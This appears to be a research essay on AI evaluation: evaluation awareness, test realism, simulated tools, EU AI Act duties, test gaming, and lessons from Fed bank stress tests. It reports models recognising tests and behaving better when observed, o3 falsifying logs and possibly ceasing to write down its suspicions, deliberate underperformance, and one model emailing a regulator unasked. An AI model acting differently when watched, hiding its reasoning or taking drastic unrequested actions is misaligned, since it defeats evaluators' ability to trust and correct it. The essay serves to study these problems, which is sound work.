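Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can distort a result only if some feature of the input is common in tests and rare in use, and the model's behaviour depends on that feature. The pneumonia networks that recognised a hospital from markers on its X-rays relied on a similar feature. A language model may also link the feature to being observed and behave better for that reason.

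Most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning mentioned obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

Researchers also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test unprompted. The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. It concerns alignment evaluations, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, for example whether it falsifies records under pressure. The share of these evaluations in which the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that rewarded success at tasks and came before any safety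 training. OpenAI explains the figure in a 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.

The share stayed at zero on capability tests. The model also did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it directly. The training seems to have changed how often the model raised the subject more than its ability to recognise a test. OpenAI reports a similar increase in reasoning about grading and oversight in some newer models.

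When a model reasons less about oversight or grading later in training, the cause can be unclear. In one scenario about falsifying logs, the share of o3's responses that included such reasoning fell from 54.9% at the end of an earlier training stage to 2.7% in the released model, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing its suspicions down.

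*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts of both. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did best in its family. But the scores depended on which model had written the real transcripts. This explained 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking. Every model judged real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to be less test-like than those with other models.

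Evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than 1% between the two settings, and another in which mentioning a test had little effect. But OpenAI reports that reasoning about tests did influence how often o3 misbehaved. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model's reasoning mentioned tests so often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks should state which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

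### Does a more realistic test give a different result?

Testers usually score realism by showing a model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asking which is which. If the model can't tell them apart, it will be right half the time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute simulated a coding assistant and gave it ordinary tasks taken from its staff's work. The best model identified the simulation in 62% of comparisons, and most models did worse than chance.

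When the team replaced the ordinary tasks with opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model in the comparison again judged the simulation more test-like than real use. Suspicion can therefore come from the task as well as from an unconvincing environment. Souly and colleagues think suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, since developers don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks they want to test. It also does less damage to the test, because a model given the same task in real use would presumably be just as suspicious.

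*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether making a test more realistic changes the result. In these tests, one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, while the model being tested responds. To make the scenarios more realistic, the first model drafted several versions of each move, and a copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic. The table shows how often the tested model picked the simulated transcript as the more realistic of a pair, and how its score for concerning behaviour changed.

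| Tested model | Realism before | Realism after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Even the improved tests were far from the 50% that would mean the model couldn't tell the difference. The change in behaviour also has an explanation other than awareness, because the realistic scenarios were less blatant and built up more slowly. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 had scored badly at first mainly for drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator unasked, which the realistic scenarios no longer provoked. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave together cut measured sabotage to near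 zero, so that study doesn't isolate the effect of realism either.

A cleaner comparison would keep the task the same and change only the surroundings. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes real agent sessions and continues them in simulation. It scores the realism of both the original session and the continuation, so a drop in the score shows how much realism was lost in the simulation. Some of the real sessions used for comparison include misbehaviour, because otherwise a judge could treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

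Realistic tests also use computing time that could go towards looking for more failures. For about the same money, Ahlqvist and colleagues could run the auditing model for 235 turns without the added realism, instead of 30 turns with it. The worst behaviour in the longer runs was more concerning, but the scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. They recommend the longer runs while models rarely exploit their awareness of being tested, and the realistic ones once such exploitation becomes a concern.

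### Real tools can do real damage

The most realistic way to test an agent is to connect it to the systems it will use, but its mistakes could then cause real harm. If a company gave an untested hiring assistant access to its real email account, the assistant could send rejection letters to real candidates by mistake. Williams and colleagues object to letting an unreleased model act on live systems for the same reason, since the test could cause the leaks and damage it is supposed to predict.

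They had another model imitate the tools instead. It could consult the original session, a copy of the program code from that time, and records of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, close to even odds, when it had all of them. The experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees.

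That result is encouraging, but the researchers had refined the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might detect more. The original session is also less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is when a test is most likely to reveal something new. A provider can make the test closer to real use with a separate test account and made-up candidates, and then give the assistant access to real accounts gradually, with a person approving each message.

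### Duties for general models, and a recruitment case

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, but the article doesn't require test inputs that resemble real use.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, goes further. Under the code, developers should run evaluations whose results are a fair guide to a model's behaviour outside the test, and give the model tools like those it is expected to have in use. They should also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. But the code sets no minimum level of realism.

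A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model has its own duties, including making the system robust under Article 15. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through these duties with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their example, another firm's language model extracts information from CVs, scores applicants against a job description and produces a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision. They turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions. The questions cover whether the test data represent the real context of use, which languages the system supports, and whether a change in another firm's model could cause errors, among other things.

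The company may be unable to answer some of these questions, because the model's developer only has to give it general information about the model and its training data. The more detailed documentation goes to the authorities. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Code's documentation form does little to close this gap. Under the Act, the two firms are expected to close it through a written agreement, but a large developer can usually dictate the terms.

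The gap hinders shift tests less than it hinders some of the other duties. To find out whether the system scores Austrian CVs as reliably as German ones, the company needs recent CVs from both countries and recruiters' judgements of them, but not the training data.

Updates are a harder problem because the developer may replace the model while the hiring system is in use. The company should negotiate advance notice of changes and enough time with the old version to run the same CVs through both.

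## Who should choose the shifts and set the pass mark?

The company with the hiring assistant decides for itself which Austrian CVs to test and how many errors are too many. Most providers under the EU's AI Act are in the same position, at least until standards arrive. A standards body, a regulator or an independent tester could make these choices instead:

| Who decides | Expertise | Cost | Comparability | Main opportunity for gaming |
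|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider, which justifies its choice | Knows the product best, but perhaps not the places where customers use it | Each provider pays for its own tests, and someone has to review each justification | Poor, because every provider runs a different test | Choosing mild shifts, a flattering metric or a narrow domain |
| A standards body, which publishes a catalogue | Pools the knowledge of many firms, though large firms can send more people | Shared, but updates are slow | Good among products of the same kind | Training on the published tests, or lobbying for easy ones |
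| A regulator, which sets common scenarios | Sees the whole market, but needs specialists who are hard to hire | High for the public | Best, since every system faces the same conditions | Preparing for the announced scenario and little else |
| An independent tester with secret data | Skilled at testing, but may know little about the use | High, because the tester has to keep collecting fresh cases | Good if the data stay similar from year to year | Resubmitting until a version passes, or getting hold of the data |

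### Narrowing the domain until the system passes

A provider that chooses its own domain of use can turn a failure into a pass without touching the software. Suppose the interview software must classify at least 85% of answers correctly under every declared condition:

| Interviews | Share of actual use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, headset | 50% | 94% |
| Germany, laptop microphone | 25% | 90% |
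| Austria, headset | 10% | 86% |
| Austria, laptop microphone | 15% | 74% |

The software fails because of the last row. If the company adds a line to its instructions requiring Austrian candidates to wear a headset, the row falls outside the domain and the software passes. Recruiters in Graz will probably ignore the line, and their candidates will get the same errors as before.

A regulator can't simply ban narrow domains, because a company may declare one as an honest warning. It could instead ask what share of actual use falls inside the domain, which is 85% here. It could also require the software to recognise a laptop microphone and refuse to score the interview, just as an automated car has to recognise when it is leaving its operating domain. The company would then lose sales by narrowing the domain, so it would have a reason to fix the fault. If a regulator or standards body sets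 the same test conditions for everyone, companies can't pass by narrowing the domain, but some will be tested on conditions that their customers never meet.

### What an outsider can find out

An independent tester doesn't always need the provider's help. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) describes how an auditor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs can detect that a group was under-represented in the training data. The auditor trains a comparison model on representative data, then trains a classifier to tell the two models apart by their accuracy on batches of cases. If the classifier tells them apart much better for one group of people than for another, the auditor suspects under-representation. To learn how large a difference can arise by chance, the auditor repeats the exercise with two comparison models.

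The method had an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00 in experiments on real datasets. But the auditor has to know roughly how the company trained its model and be able to train a similar one, which is feasible for a small credit model but not for a large language model. The audit also identifies only a likely cause of poor performance, so the auditor still needs labelled cases to measure the drop.

### How the Federal Reserve sets its scenarios

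American banks have the longest experience with scenarios that a regulator chooses. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tested whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The test covers banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets.

Each scenario describes how economic variables change over two years. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Fed stresses that this is not a forecast. The Fed uses models to estimate each bank's losses and income under the scenario, and then calculates how far the bank's capital ratio would fall. This ratio is roughly shareholders' money as a share of risk-weighted assets.

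To keep scenarios severe but plausible, the Fed has used guides based on past recessions. Its long-standing guide for unemployment is a rise of 3 to 5 points, or more if that is needed to reach 10%. Unemployment that starts at 7% therefore peaks between 10% and 12%, while unemployment that starts at 4% has to rise by 6 points. This makes the scenario harsher in good times, when banks are most tempted to take risks. The Fed still has to use judgement, because the guide gives a range and the other variables have to fit the scenario. It revised the 2026 shock to trading portfolios before finalising it, partly to make it more plausible.

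In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital requirements, despite hypothetical loan losses of more than $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 points.

### Secret models and the 2026 reform

The Fed published its scenarios and descriptions of its models, but not the full models. A bank whose capital requirement rose often couldn't work out why, or check whether the Fed had made a mistake. Requirements also moved from year to year more than the banks thought their business justified. In December 2024 the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and other business groups sued the Fed, arguing that it was in effect setting binding rules without the public comment that US law requires.

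The case for secrecy is that a bank that knows the model can exploit its errors. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 2% loss in a recession on one type of loan that would actually lose 6%, and correctly predicts a 5% loss on another. A bank that moves $10 billion from the second type to the first lowers its predicted loss by $300 million but raises its true loss by $100 million. If every bank does the same, the whole system becomes exposed to the same error.

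In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed ending most of the secrecy. It asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises regulations, reports that the proposal also included guides for more economic variables, similar to those for unemployment and house prices. The Fed then left capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could correct its models first.

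The Fed's board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. A Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, describes two further changes. Banks with large trading portfolios will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count the one that hurts the bank more. This makes it harder for a bank to arrange its portfolio around one expected shock. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results.

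The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly movement in capital requirements by about half, which is what simple arithmetic predicts for the averaging. If x_t is a bank's result in year t, the average changes by

(x_t + x_{t−1})/2 − (x_{t−1} + x_{t−2})/2 = (x_t − x_{t−2})/2.

When a bank's results vary independently around a constant level, averaging each year's result with the previous year's typically halves the year-to-year change. But the average also responds more slowly to real changes. If a bank's position worsens by 2 points, only 1 point shows in the first year. For an AI product that changes with every update, the same averaging could hide a new version's bad results by combining them with an old version's good ones.

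Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, said the test would lose credibility and no longer assess capital effectively. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had argued that public feedback would correct deficiencies in the models. Both could be right, because comments can remove some errors while disclosure makes the rest easier to exploit.

### Do banks adapt to the test?

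Research on earlier rounds suggests that they do, even without the full models. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014, so a bank could learn much of what it needed from the previous year's result. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks improved their capital ratios more than other banks in the test's starting quarter, and that the improvement later reversed.

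The regulator wants some adaptation. Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020) report in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* that the banks most affected by the tests moved lending away from riskier areas and charged more for small loans. Total lending didn't fall, because smaller banks lent more. Whether this made the system safer depends on how well the smaller banks judge those loans.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, illustrate the risk of a fully public test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes how their regulator published its stress test model and then left the parameters unchanged for years while mortgage lending changed. That change was a distribution shift for the model itself, and the companies still met the capital requirement it produced until shortly before the government took them over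 in 2008.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The theoretical paper *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that a bank may avoid useful but risky investments if it can't tell which of them would make it fail the test. In their model, partial disclosure is sometimes best. A natural way to apply this to AI tests is to publish the conditions, such as accents and microphones, but keep the recordings secret. A provider would then know what to prepare for but couldn't memorise the answers.

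### Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank stress test uses predictions from the Fed's models to measure whether a bank has enough capital. It doesn't show whether the bank's own credit model would rank applicants correctly in a recession. Testing that requires data on applicants and their repayments, whereas the Fed's scenario supplies an unemployment rate.

Banks and AI providers also differ in how they can respond to a failed test. A bank can hold more capital, which absorbs losses from any cause, including those that no scenario covered. AI providers have no equivalent remedy. For example, retraining a diagnostic tool for a new scanner may not make it more accurate for older patients. The choice of scenarios therefore matters more for AI than for banks.

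Common scenarios also suit banks because banks operate in the same economy. Credit models could share a recession scenario for the same reason, but that scenario would be irrelevant to a tuberculosis classifier.

### What US guidance says about banks' own models

The closer parallel is the guidance on model risk, which concerns whether a bank's models predict well. Three US banking regulators revised it in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve published the new version as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its passage on testing says tests "may include" checks on cases the developers did not use and on data from other periods, comparisons of alternative assumptions, and an assessment of data quality. The passage doesn't mention stress tests of models or list any shifts.

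The 2011 guidance it replaced, SR 11-7, was more specific. It called for testing models under a variety of market conditions, including scenarios outside ordinary expectations, and with extreme inputs to find where they stop working. The new text deals with change mainly after release. It describes monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and considering further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. The second point is the most relevant to the lender that opens on the coast.

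The guidance also has limited force and scope. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers AI models such as a neural network for credit scoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI, including a bank's customer chatbot, as too new and fast-changing. The regulators plan to ask for information on the excluded systems, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

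### Catalogues, entry limits and sandboxes

Tamponi and colleagues would give most of the work to standards bodies. General standards would define the terms and principles. Below them, each domain, such as recruitment or radiology, would have its own standard listing the disturbances that matter there, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a shared repository that links each risk to recommended tests, benchmarks and their known limits. Providers could add methods and experiences, which would remain informal advice until the standards bodies adopted them.

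The repository addresses a weakness of standards, which take years to revise. But a provider gains by proposing a test that its own product passes, and has little reason to report a failure that its competitors haven't noticed. Someone also has to keep the repository current, and Tamponi and colleagues point out that the OECD's existing catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI is out of date. They want the list of disturbances to be exhaustive, but concede that nobody can identify every risk. A duty to add each serious failure in deployed systems, like the reporting duties for automated vehicles, would probably improve the list more than voluntary contributions would.

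A catalogue still lacks pass marks. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, suggests that benchmarks could inform entry standards for high-risk uses. These standards would set how badly a system may perform on the group where it does worst, how much damage to the input it must tolerate, and how far its performance may fall on unfamiliar data. The survey would combine these requirements with monitoring and published documents that state the supported domain, known failures and the changes that trigger a new test.

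They give no figures, and whether a system meets a pass mark for its worst group depends on who draws the groups. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a system gets 88% of 400 answers from Vienna right but only 68% of 100 answers from Graz. It fails if Vienna and Graz are separate groups but passes if they are combined as "Austria", because it gets 420 of the 500 answers right, or 84%. So whoever sets the pass mark also has to define the groups, which takes the kind of local knowledge about each use that Tamponi and colleagues want in domain standards.

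Regulatory sandboxes would involve the regulator before any limits are set. Under the AI Act, these are controlled environments in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, sometimes in real conditions. The authority sees how the system performs with real users, and the provider gets advice on which shifts matter. Tamponi and colleagues favour sandboxes for particular domains, because one general sandbox can hardly meet the needs of both a hospital and a bank. However, sandboxes are small. A trial with two employers in Vienna can reveal an unexpected problem but provides little evidence about employers in general. A friendly authority may also find it awkward to fail a company it has advised for a year.

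### Can any test support the regulation of deep learning?

All these arrangements assume that test results tell us something about later performance. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that this assumption fails for deep learning. Regulators can test a car in a few crashes, they say, because they can use physics to extend the results to other crashes. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds. Researchers use pharmacology in a similar way to generalize from drug trials. Deep learning, they argue, has no such theory. A network may use any correlation in its training data, and because nobody knows which ones it uses, nobody can pick test cases that represent the rest.

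Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In a test with six questions, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses any request containing that word gets a perfect score, but it explains how to build a bomb to a child who asks without saying "help". They conclude that a benchmark of any size leaves future behaviour unknown.

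The example shows that six badly chosen questions are worthless, but it doesn't support the conclusion about size. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from children is dangerous and half of those don't contain the word "help". A random sample of 10,000 real requests will contain about five that the toy wrongly answers, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. The tester would therefore almost certainly catch the fault without a theory of how the toy works, as long as the sample comes from the population that will use the toy.

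The older technologies also depend less on theory than the argument suggests. In the 1990s, airbags that had passed American crash tests killed children and small adults in low-speed collisions, because the tests used dummies the size of an average man. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades based on trials, although its mechanism is still unclear. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that theories in these fields are imperfect, but reply that each failure improves the theory of cars or drugs, whereas deep learning has no theory to improve. But regulators can respond to a failure by changing the sample, as they did when they added smaller dummies.

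Stanovsky and colleagues raise the harder objection that developers who keep changing a model until it passes will end up fitting the quirks of the test, even if the data are secret. This is a serious problem for public leaderboards. An independent tester can limit it by reporting only "pass" or "fail" and capping the number of attempts. Until a version passes, the provider has learned only that every earlier one failed, so the secret data can't guide its changes. With ten attempts, the chance that an inadequate version gets through is at most ten times the chance for one attempt. To keep the total at 5%, the tester has to hold each attempt to 0.5%. If a system must make no errors to show that its error rate is below 1%, the tester then needs 528 cases instead of 299, which is still feasible. Giving the provider detailed feedback on the errors would remove this protection.

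Regulators have already accepted a limited claim of this kind. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and it met the pass marks set beforehand for the share of ill patients detected and the share of healthy patients cleared. The claim covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and only images from a particular camera.

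The objection still largely holds outside the sampled population. Regulators have no theory for predicting how far from the tested conditions a result still holds, and guesses can be badly wrong, as with the tissue classifiers that did equally well at familiar hospitals but not at a new one. A random sample of ordinary requests also provides little evidence about how the system will respond to people who are trying to break it. A defensible claim therefore specifies the version, population and period it covers, and lapses if monitoring shows that any of them has changed.

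Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require a person to approve every output in high-risk uses, whatever the system's test results, and warning labels in other uses. They acknowledge that the person may approve outputs without properly checking them. Finding out whether this happens also requires statistical evidence, from testing the person and the system together on real cases, as the German mammography study did with radiologists.

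To settle the dispute, defenders of testing would have to publish a predicted range of performance for many products before release, then compare it with performance in use. If they state 95% ranges, about 95% of those ranges should contain the actual result. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour are an early attempt, with mixed results. Critics would have to show that such ranges miss the actual result much more often than stated, even when the test cases come from the declared domain and nobody has reused them. They would also have to show that human approval prevents more harm than a tested system with monitoring, in the same use and at a comparable cost.
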